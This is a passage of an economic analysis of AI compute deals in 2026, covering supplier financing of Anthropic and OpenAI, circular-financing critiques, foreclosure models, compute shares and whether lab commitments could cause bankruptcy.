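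The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, although each company can waive its own limit. Money that would take an investor over its limit becomes an interest-free loan. Amazon already holds $6.2 billion of these loans from earlier deals. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial contracts.

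Those loans are now worth far more than Amazon lent, because they can convert into shares. On 30 September Amazon valued its loans and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Amazon therefore has a strong reason beyond cloud revenue to want Anthropic to remain valuable.

### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) points out that the agreement was only a letter of intent. Nvidia would have invested in stages, at an average of about $10 billion per gigawatt, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

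Nvidia estimates its revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt. At its gross margin for the quarter that ended in October 2026, that would produce about $30 billion of gross profit. Nvidia could therefore have invested $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt and still had about $20 billion of that profit left, along with a larger stake in OpenAI.

Nvidia and OpenAI never signed a final agreement for the $100 billion investment. Nvidia had warned of this possibility in a securities filing soon after the announcement, and talks stalled in January. In February 2026 Nvidia instead committed $30 billion for OpenAI shares, with no deployment milestones. At the same time, OpenAI made binding commitments to use Nvidia's hardware, so the investment and the chip purchases remained connected.

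Amazon committed $50 billion and SoftBank $30 billion in the same funding round, which closed in March with $122 billion in total commitments. Nvidia and Amazon, two of OpenAI's compute suppliers, accounted for $80 billion of the total, or 66%.

### Oracle's borrowing for OpenAI

Oracle has to pay for much of OpenAI's capacity long before OpenAI pays for it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle earns much less cash than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it has had to raise money for the buildings and equipment. In February 2026 it said it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half from debt and half from shares and related securities.

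Oracle sold a further $20 billion of debt and shares in November. On 20 November, a minute after US markets closed, it posted that it had "secured all the funding we need" to fulfil the OpenAI contract and dismissed in advance any reports to the contrary. Its shares then rose by as much as 3.3%, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

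Oracle's announcement is good evidence that it has arranged the money to build, but much weaker evidence that the contract will pay off, because that depends on OpenAI paying for the capacity over several years. Oracle expects positive free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) only from December 2027, the start of the second half of its 2028 financial year. Until then it will probably rely on money it has already raised.

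Selling shares is safer for Oracle than borrowing the whole amount, because shareholders can't demand repayment if OpenAI disappoints and they lose money. Part of the funding is vendor financing, so a supplier may be helping Oracle buy equipment to serve OpenAI. Oracle didn't name the vendors, and it described further private talks with them as "just additional options".

### The dispute over circular financing

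Critics call these arrangements circular because money can leave a supplier as an investment and return as a sale. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything. The higher revenue may raise the chip maker's share price, which would make the next deal easier to fund.

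Rising valuations can add to the effect. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites a Fortune report that around half of Amazon's and Google's recent profit gains from AI came from marking up their Anthropic stakes. These gains aren't cash and could reverse if Anthropic's value fell.

Another criticism is that the financing depends on too few companies. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it all. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom had to follow. Competition between chip makers may therefore be pushing them to take on more of the labs' risk.

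Defenders of supplier financing point out that suppliers have long financed their customers. General Motors set up a finance company in 1919 to lend to dealers and car buyers, and aircraft makers often help airlines pay for planes. A supplier may be well placed to lend because it understands the equipment and can find another user if the customer stops paying. A young lab may have plenty of customers but too little credit history to borrow cheaply.

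Vendor financing can work, but it has also gone badly wrong. The telecoms equipment maker Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000. Many young telecoms companies then failed, and Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales. Car buyers who borrow from General Motors usually have wages that don't depend on the company, whereas many of Lucent's customers needed continued investment to survive. The frontier labs fall somewhere between car buyers and Lucent's customers.

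Whether a supplier's investment distorts its sales also depends on the price it pays for the shares. If Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, it has made an ordinary investment. If the shares are worth only $6 billion, Nvidia has in effect given the lab a $4 billion discount on its chips, and its reported revenue would be $4 billion too high. The price is more likely to be fair if investors that sell nothing to the lab pay the same price and put in a large part of the money.

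### How to tell whether demand is real

One useful measure is how much a supplier gives a lab compared with what the lab spends with it:

supplier-funded share = money from the supplier ÷ purchases from that supplier

| Supplier and lab | Money from the supplier | Purchases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Up to $42 billion in notes | $125.2 billion of chip rent | 34% |
| Google and Anthropic | $10 billion of shares, up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion | 25% |
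| Amazon and Anthropic | $5 billion of shares, up to $15 billion more | At least $110.0 billion | 18% |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, abandoned plan | Up to $10 billion per gigawatt | About $40 billion per gigawatt | 25% |

The table leaves out older investments and Broadcom's guarantees, which cost Broadcom money only if Anthropic defaults. Even so, Anthropic will have to find most of the money for these contracts elsewhere. The shares in the table could be much higher in the early years, because the suppliers may provide their money well before Anthropic makes most of its purchases. Google's first $10 billion alone would cover about seven months of Anthropic's average minimum purchases.

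A stronger test is whether a lab's customers pay enough to cover its compute. Anthropic passed this test in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent 58% of its revenue on compute. The test should exclude what Google, Amazon and Microsoft pay for Anthropic's models, but even if those payments made up 40% of revenue, the remaining 60% would have covered the compute bill. This is good evidence that most of Anthropic's demand is real.

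OpenAI does worse on this test, although the available figures are older. Smalera noted that The Information put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at roughly $5.7 billion and its operating margin at about −122%. Its costs were therefore around $12.7 billion, of which revenue covered about 45%. Investors had to pay for the rest, so it matters more that two suppliers provided most of the money in its latest funding round.

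A company that is losing money can still have real demand for chips. OpenAI, for example, may need every chip it buys to train a model that later earns a profit. But when a supplier funds the training, the resulting order doesn't prove that anyone will pay for the model.

Labs also buy compute without supplier financing, as Anthropic did with its expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. A lab buying chips mainly because suppliers offered it money would have little reason to pay so much extra for capacity it could use immediately.

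Nvidia cut its planned investment in OpenAI from $100 billion to $30 billion, and OpenAI still committed to buy Nvidia's systems. This suggests that OpenAI's demand didn't depend on the original offer, but it is only a partial test because Amazon and other investors provided another $92 billion in the same round. A better test would be whether OpenAI kept ordering at the same rate after its suppliers stopped investing and it had to rely on its customers and outside lenders.

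## Whether advance buying entrenches the leading labs

Advance contracts have given a few labs claims on compute that suppliers have yet to build. The worry is foreclosure, which in economics means cutting rivals off from something they need or making it more expensive for them. There is mixed but fairly serious evidence that advance buying helps the top few labs widen their lead over everyone else, and only weak evidence that it locks in the ranking among those few.

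### Making compute dearer for rivals

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit by making its competitors' inputs more expensive, even if its own costs also rise. The competitors then raise their prices, which lets the company raise its own. The tactic is profitable if the company's price rises by more than its average cost does. It can raise profits immediately and doesn't require any competitor to leave the market, unlike selling below cost to drive one out.

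Suppose suppliers can deliver 100 units of compute this year and a leading lab normally uses 30. The other labs' demand is

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price of a unit and Q the number of units left for them. With 70 units left, they pay 30 each. If the leader books 60 units, only 40 are left and the price doubles to 60. The other labs then spend 2,400 instead of 2,100 and get 43% less compute.

The leader would raise the price just as much by buying 60 units on the spot market, where companies buy capacity for immediate use. The price rise alone is therefore not an argument against long contracts, but these contracts can have two other effects.

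An advance contract can give the leader priority when supply falls short. Suppose the leader has ordered 60 of the year's 100 units, and a late factory cuts supply to 80. If suppliers reduce every delivery by a fifth, the leader gets 48 units and the others get 32, at a price of 68. If the leader's contract entitles it to all 60, the others get only 20 and pay 80.

Advance buying can also help finance new supply. If the leader's order leads suppliers to build 30 extra units, the other labs have 70 units again and the price returns to 30. If suppliers build 45 extra units, the price falls to 15. But construction can take years, so the other labs may have to pay 60 in the meantime, and some may run out of money before prices fall.

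Booking compute just to keep it from rivals would be a poor investment in this example. Suppose the leader leaves its extra 30 units idle, and each unit of compute produces one unit of AI service. If the other labs pass on their whole cost increase, the price of the service rises by 30. The leader then earns 900 more on the 30 units it sells, but at the market price its own compute bill rises from 900 to 3,600. Even if it had fixed the price at 30 in advance, the idle units would cost 900, so it would only break even and would do much better to use them. Foreclosure is therefore more plausible as a side effect of a lab's expansion than as its purpose.

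Salop and Scheffman's argument also depends on rivals having no good substitute for the input. This is mostly true of compute, since a lab can choose among several kinds of accelerators but can't train a frontier model without them.

### Contracts that keep out other suppliers

A long contract can also keep a customer from switching to a better supplier. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (Aghion and Bolton, 1987) gives an example, shown here with its figures multiplied by 100. A customer will pay up to 100 for a product that the existing supplier makes for 50. A new supplier may appear, and its cost could be anything from 0 to 100.

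Without a contract, the customer pays 50 if the newcomer has lower costs than the existing supplier and 100 if it doesn't, for an average of 75. The customer therefore loses nothing on average by signing a contract at 75, even one with a penalty of 50 for leaving. But a newcomer must then charge 25 or less to win the customer, so its chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%. A newcomer with costs of 40 stays out even though it is more efficient than the existing supplier.

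The existing supplier in this model stands for a cloud company or chip maker, so the contract protects those firms rather than the labs. A take-or-pay minimum can be an even harsher penalty, since a lab that leaves early may owe the whole price. But it commits the lab only up to the minimum, and Anthropic has needed far more. New suppliers have won some of the business. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, a company best known for speeding up websites.

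The barrier would matter more in a slump, when a lab that wasn't using all the compute it had committed to buy would have little reason to try a new supplier's chips. Customer commitments give labs less protection from one another, because many of Anthropic's customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

### Capacity as a deterrent

Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) how a company can discourage a newcomer from entering a market by paying for capacity before the newcomer decides. Suppose the price of each unit of AI service is 100 minus the total number of units on sale. Each unit needs capacity that costs 40, and a newcomer must also spend 300 to train its first competitive model.

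If both labs choose their capacity at the same time, each sells 20 units at a price of 60. The newcomer earns 400 before its training cost and 100 after, so it enters.

Now suppose the established lab has already paid for 30 units. Using them costs it nothing more, so it will sell all 30 even if the newcomer enters. The newcomer's best option is to sell 15 units at 55, which earns 225 and doesn't cover the cost of training. The newcomer therefore stays out, and the established lab sells its 30 units at 70.

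The deterrent works only if the established lab can't cancel the capacity it has booked. If it could, it would cut its output to 20 after the newcomer arrived, and the newcomer would know this. Anthropic's cloud minimums therefore fit Dixit's model much better than its SpaceXAI contracts do, because those contracts are easy to cancel.

Even firm minimums may deter less than they do in the model, because a lab can use spare chips for research or perhaps rent them out. If the established lab could rent out its capacity for 40 a unit, each unit it used itself would cost it 40 in lost rent, so it would no longer flood the market. Restrictions on resale make the deterrent stronger.

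The model also assumes that the established lab can serve enough customers to push prices down. This assumption doesn't hold for 2026, when Anthropic had trouble finding enough compute for its existing customers, but it could hold in 2029 if demand grows more slowly than the labs expect.

### How advance sales can increase competition

In *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*, Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila (1993) studied the selling side of the market, where sellers can sell some of their product in advance, and reached the opposite conclusion.

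Suppose two producers have no costs and face a price equal to 100 minus their total output. Without advance sales, each produces about 33 units, the price is about 33 and each earns about 1,111. With one round of advance sales, each sells 20 units early and another 20 later, so the price falls to 20 and each earns 800.

A producer that has already sold part of its output no longer loses money on that part when the price falls, so it produces more. If only one of two producers sold in advance, it would earn 1,250 and the other would earn 625. Neither can safely avoid selling in advance, and their customers benefit. More rounds of advance sales push the price closer to cost.

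Clouds and neoclouds sell compute, so on this model their long contracts should make it cheaper for everyone, including small labs. But this holds only if suppliers can increase output, which they can't do quickly when power, memory and packaging are scarce. Suppliers must also be able to see how much their competitors have sold. They announce the size of many contracts but hide the prices.

Philippe Mahenc and François Salanié found in 2004 that advance trading can raise prices when firms selling different products compete by setting prices instead of quantities. The original model, in which firms set quantities, probably fits clouds better because they decide years ahead how much to build. Together, the models suggest that a small lab will face high prices and a poor place in the queue at first, then get some relief when the capacity paid for by the leaders arrives.

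### Who uses the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best figures on compute use. They are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, the main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

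| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five labs together used about 38% of the total. If chips took six months to go into service instead of three, the world total would be about 12 million and the labs' share would be 51%. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

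No single lab came close to cornering the supply of compute. OpenAI took perhaps 13% of the compute that came into use in 2025, assuming the world total tripled that year. But much of the world's compute isn't for sale. Google uses about half of its machine-learning compute outside its cloud business, and Meta uses most of its chips itself. Excluding this compute leaves about 12 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly a quarter of them.

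Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A small lab looking for capacity is therefore likely to deal, directly or indirectly, with a company that has its own AI products.

### Prices and access for smaller labs

The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. At the new price, a lab with a fixed budget could rent about 23% fewer hours, while a lab that had signed a long contract at the old price still got the same number of hours.

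However, unlike in the worked example, the leaders' purchases have not reduced the compute left for others. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute in 2025 while the world total tripled, everyone else still had about 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. Prices rose because demand grew faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers' planned investment of nearly $700 billion for the year was too little to meet demand.

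The clearest evidence that long contracts affected access is older and comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report that drew on internal documents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. One cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this was encouraging hoarding.

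In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't commit to long-term deals. Developers reported waiting months for chips at the major clouds that year, and one developer told reporters that getting AI servers required an existing contract or prepayment. The FTC staff didn't know whether the situation had improved.

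These startups may have been willing to pay the going hourly rate, but a startup with money for 18 months can't credibly promise to rent chips for five years. A supplier that needs to borrow will prefer a customer that can. Advance contracting therefore favours labs with good credit or rich backers over labs that have good ideas but neither of these.

A new lab can still get capacity if it raises enough money. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that it would supply TPUs to Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no product, and Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, had also invested in the lab. A supplier may provide chips to such a lab partly because it wants a stake in the company.

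Labs could also still buy compute at short notice in 2026, but at a premium. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can survive such a loss, but a smaller lab paying the same premium might not.

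### Chinese labs

Chinese labs are short of compute mainly because of US export controls, so their shortage is weak evidence about the effect of advance buying. Since October 2022 the United States has barred or restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have used weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, domestic chips from Huawei and others, smuggled chips, and capacity rented abroad, especially in South-East Asia. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

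American labs' bookings probably hurt Chinese labs most when the Chinese labs rent abroad, because there both groups compete for the same chips and buildings. Chinese labs also have much less money to spend. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

Even so, they have stayed fairly close to the leaders. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on Epoch AI's measure of cyber skills in October 2026. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A lab can apparently follow the leaders this closely with far less compute, perhaps because it can learn from their published work and their models' answers.

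### Anthropic's 11 months of deals

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the claim that early bookings lock in the leaders. It owned almost no hardware, had less compute than OpenAI and underestimated its own needs. Yet when demand for its Claude Code and Cowork agents surprised it, it signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

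Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* had already announced access to up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt due in 2026. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic added up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, as well as SpaceX's GPUs, according to a company announcement posted by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund. The two five-gigawatt deals alone could provide about seven times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025.

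Anthropic could do this because other companies put up the money. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, made up of the $34.5 billion for TPUs and about $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies Anthropic with the capacity, and Google promises lenders some protection if Fluidstack stops paying.

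Google and Amazon both wanted a large customer for their own chips, which compete with Nvidia's, so they had a reason to help a lab that was behind. Nvidia's dominance may therefore have made it easier for Anthropic to catch up.

Anthropic had more money and closer ties to suppliers than an ordinary newcomer, though. By late 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion in it and Google $2.55 billion. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Its expansion shows that a well-connected lab in third place can overtake others by signing compute contracts, but it doesn't show that a lab with little revenue and no supplier among its shareholders could do the same. The expansion also helped cause the shortage that made compute more expensive for such labs.

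### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A lab that rents from a competitor risks losing its capacity and revealing its plans, as Anthropic has warned investors. FTC staff reviewed documents that showed cloud companies learning about their partners' business. One cloud company described its partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. One viewed weekly data on its partner's revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

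Whether a supplier would also withhold compute depends on what it would lose. If cutting off Anthropic's compute reduced the value of Amazon's $238.7 billion stake in the company by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments.

The same investment could make Amazon less willing to supply Anthropic's competitors. FTC staff raised this possibility about these partnerships generally. Amazon has since invested in OpenAI too, so it now has reasons to favour both labs. The labs most at risk are those in which no major supplier owns a stake.

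Google has a stronger motive to hold Anthropic back, because its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. It could also bear the lost revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 4.1% of the revenue of Google's parent, compared with 63% of SpaceX's. At one of the Fluidstack sites, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. So far, though, Google has kept selling Anthropic more capacity.

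Suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. According to its prospectus, strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the voting power. Suppliers are more likely to influence Anthropic by deciding when capacity arrives and what happens when a contract ends.

Switching suppliers can also be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving 17 months later, based on changes to its public code that FTC staff examined. Software written for Amazon's or Nvidia's chips doesn't run on another company's chips without changes. Anthropic reduces this problem by using several kinds of chip.

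Some legal restrictions have loosened since the staff wrote. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it accepted a right to match other suppliers' offers instead. It gave up that right in October. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

### Competition inquiries

The FTC staff reached no view on whether the partnerships broke the law. They studied only three partnerships, using company documents up to September 2024, and called for a much fuller analysis of the market. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) that the report's significance under the new administration was uncertain.

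Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same partnerships as possible mergers and decided that none qualified for a full investigation. It closed the Amazon–Anthropic case in September 2024, Google–Anthropic that November and Microsoft–OpenAI in March 2025. These decisions show little about foreclosure, because the regulator was asking whether an investor had gained enough influence over a sufficiently large lab, and a supplier can favour one customer over another without having influence over either.

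In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California, claiming that its exclusive contract had restricted OpenAI's supply of compute and so raised ChatGPT's price. To win on Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, the subscribers would need to show that OpenAI could have got cheaper or more plentiful compute elsewhere. That may be difficult because every large cloud was short of chips at the time.

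### Whether the top labs are pulling away

The leaders' share of the world's compute is rising. OpenAI and Anthropic used between 15% and 20% of it at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, which would give them 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five.

That calculation can't extend much further, because a company that already uses most of the world's compute can't keep growing faster than the total. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. But even a few years of such growth would leave much less compute for other labs, and the biggest buyers' contracts would determine who got new capacity first.

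The gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The October figure of six to seven months covers only cyber skills, so it doesn't show that the overall gap has grown. Open-weight models keep powerful AI available to companies that can't train their own, although someone still has to pay for the compute to train and run them.

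It is also hard to tell how much of the leaders' growing share is due to advance buying. With their revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI could have outbid most other labs on the spot market too. Long contracts probably add most to their advantage when suppliers are deciding what to build and whom to serve first, since a poorer lab can't take part in those decisions.

### Whether the order among them is fixed

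Anthropic's compute bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $18.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. If its spending stays at the third-quarter level in the fourth quarter, its 2026 total will be almost $29 billion, or 58% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic would catch up about two years later.

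Spending more hasn't guaranteed OpenAI the lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in June and credited its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

Building early didn't secure SpaceXAI's position either. In 2026 it rented capacity to Google as well as Anthropic, two of its main competitors. At Abilene, Microsoft replaced OpenAI, in which it was a major shareholder. In both cases the capacity went to another very large company, so the order among the largest companies changed but no smaller company joined them.

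The contracts signed in 2026 may have more effect later, because much of the capacity arrives from 2027 onwards. A lab that finds in 2028 that it ordered too little will have to wait for new buildings, take over a competitor's unwanted capacity or pay the short-term price. If its competitors ordered too much, it could get a better deal than they did.

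## Whether the commitments could bankrupt a lab

A lab that orders too much compute goes bankrupt only if it also runs out of money. Anthropic has enough to get through 2027 even if its revenue stops growing, but its payments after that are much larger. OpenAI can probably get through 2027 if it meets its own forecasts, but its revenue in late 2026 was nearly 20% below them.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

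Anthropic owes much of its compute bill whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice. According to Kahn, customers in June 2026 had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That is about 15% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic must pay in the 12 months after 30 September, and some of the $10.8 billion may arrive after those 12 months. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with minimum spending, which should gradually reduce the mismatch.

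Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers using more. Rijo reported that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Usage that grew this quickly could also shrink quickly if a competitor offered a better or cheaper model.

Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) gives an example from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many labs' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 23.9% of estimated spending there soon after its September release, but GPT-6.2 Astra took only 5.9% at the same point after its November release. But OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily. A large company that has built its software around one lab's model would probably take longer to switch.

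### A coverage test for Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it stayed there for four quarters, Anthropic would take in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it has to pay. If revenue grew 10% each quarter, Anthropic would take in about $87 billion, and if it grew 47% each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, about $195 billion.

Revenue also has to cover salaries and everything else. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. Compute accounted for roughly $9.8 billion of that and non-cash charges for a donation matching programme for $2.0 billion. The remaining $5.7 billion was about a third of revenue. If other costs stay at a third of revenue, the coverage ratio is

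coverage = (2/3 × revenue) ÷ $70.7 billion

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over four quarters | Left for compute | Coverage ratio | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | $45 billion | 0.64 | −$25 billion |
| 10% | $87 billion | $58 billion | 0.82 | −$13 billion |
| 47% | $195 billion | $130 billion | 1.84 | +$59 billion |

Anthropic would break even on this test if its revenue grew by about 19% a quarter. Huxiu reported that its annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, an increase of about 14%, which is most of the growth needed for a quarter. Even if revenue then stayed at $81 billion, the shortfall would be about $17 billion.

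Anthropic can easily cover any of these shortfalls with the money it raised by selling shares in November. It raised more than $100 billion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If third-quarter revenue were flat, Anthropic would have about $75 billion of that left in September 2027.

The payments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue were still flat, the remaining money would last about another year, until the autumn of 2028. To make these payments without using its savings, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $176 billion a year, a little more than twice October's rate. This is a modest target for a company that grew by 47% in one quarter, but Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth to slow.

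Anthropic could also pay some of Broadcom's chip rent with interest-bearing notes. If it covered $2.1 billion of rent a quarter this way, its cash bill for the first year would fall by $8.4 billion, and its shortfall if revenue stayed flat would drop from $25 billion to $17 billion. But it would owe the $8.4 billion later, plus interest at 9% or more.

The test's $70.7 billion covers only contracts Anthropic has already signed. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter would almost certainly require a lot more short-term compute, which would add to the bill. The test also leaves out taxes, interest and late payments by customers.

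Other omissions make the test too pessimistic. Anthropic owes less if suppliers deliver late, and it can cut research and hiring if sales disappoint. It can also sell more shares. At its early December value of about $1.4 trillion, a sale of 5% would raise $70 billion, nearly a year's payments. But its share price would probably fall in the same slump that made it need the money.

The most dangerous case is therefore a fall in revenue that lasts more than a year. If revenue dropped 30% below its third-quarter level and other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would be short by about $46 billion in the first year and $92 billion in the second. It would run out of the money from its share sale well before the end of 2028 unless it renegotiated its contracts.

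### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from press reports. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. Revenue had barely changed in two months. Huxiu attributes this partly to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2 and to stronger competition from Anthropic and Google.

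OpenAI's spending has accelerated. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expected to burn roughly 80% more cash than it had earlier forecast. It burned only $3.7 billion of the $45 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, it had $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, counting stock-based pay as a cost, so revenue covered about 43% of its costs.

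OpenAI has also had difficulty raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, after some investors reduced their commitments, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion and had extended the deadline. Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI, Dina reported, because none of the big rating agencies has assessed its credit.

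Figures collected in *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) suggest that OpenAI isn't about to run out of cash, although the critic Ed Zitron sees the small round as a possible sign of desperation. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and then received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. Adding those sums and the $11 billion, then subtracting about $41 billion of spending from April to December, leaves roughly $108 billion at the end of the year. This is an estimate, because OpenAI may have other receipts and payments that haven't been reported.

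OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, which would leave about $68 billion. That forecast assumes revenue triples, from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion. If revenue reached only $50 billion and costs didn't change, OpenAI would use $95 billion and finish the year with about $13 billion. In practice, it would spend less on serving customers and would surely make other cuts before then.

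Even if OpenAI grows as planned, it will have a funding gap. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's July presentation to investors projected it would use $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, OpenAI will need $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, nearly three times what it would have left at the end of 2027. It therefore depends on investors or lenders much more than Anthropic does. It hopes to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027.

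OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in November. The companies have not made public how much of that OpenAI would owe if it used less compute than it contracted for.

### What would happen before bankruptcy

A lab that expected to run short of cash would first ask its suppliers for better terms. It might offer to extend a contract in return for lower yearly payments, or to give up capacity that a supplier hadn't yet built. A supplier with a waiting list would lose little by agreeing, but one that has borrowed against the contract may need its lenders' permission.

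Next, the lab could postpone payments it can't reduce. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom do this under an existing agreement, and other suppliers might accept notes or shares instead of cash. This helps a lab with a temporary problem, such as a late model, but if customers have left for good, it only increases the eventual debt.

A supplier or investor might then put in more money. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than twice Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, so Amazon could reasonably spend billions to protect that stake. OpenAI has backers with similar motives. Besides investing $30 billion in OpenAI, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data-centre project that OpenAI will rent, according to Huxiu. Nvidia would have good reason to provide another $10 billion if that could prevent a large claim on the guarantee.

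Another company could also buy the lab outright. A lab with strong researchers and many customers would probably attract several bidders. The most obvious buyers are the large technology companies that can afford one, but competition authorities might object if, say, Google tried to buy Anthropic. The authorities may be more lenient if the lab would otherwise close.

### Rejecting a compute contract in bankruptcy

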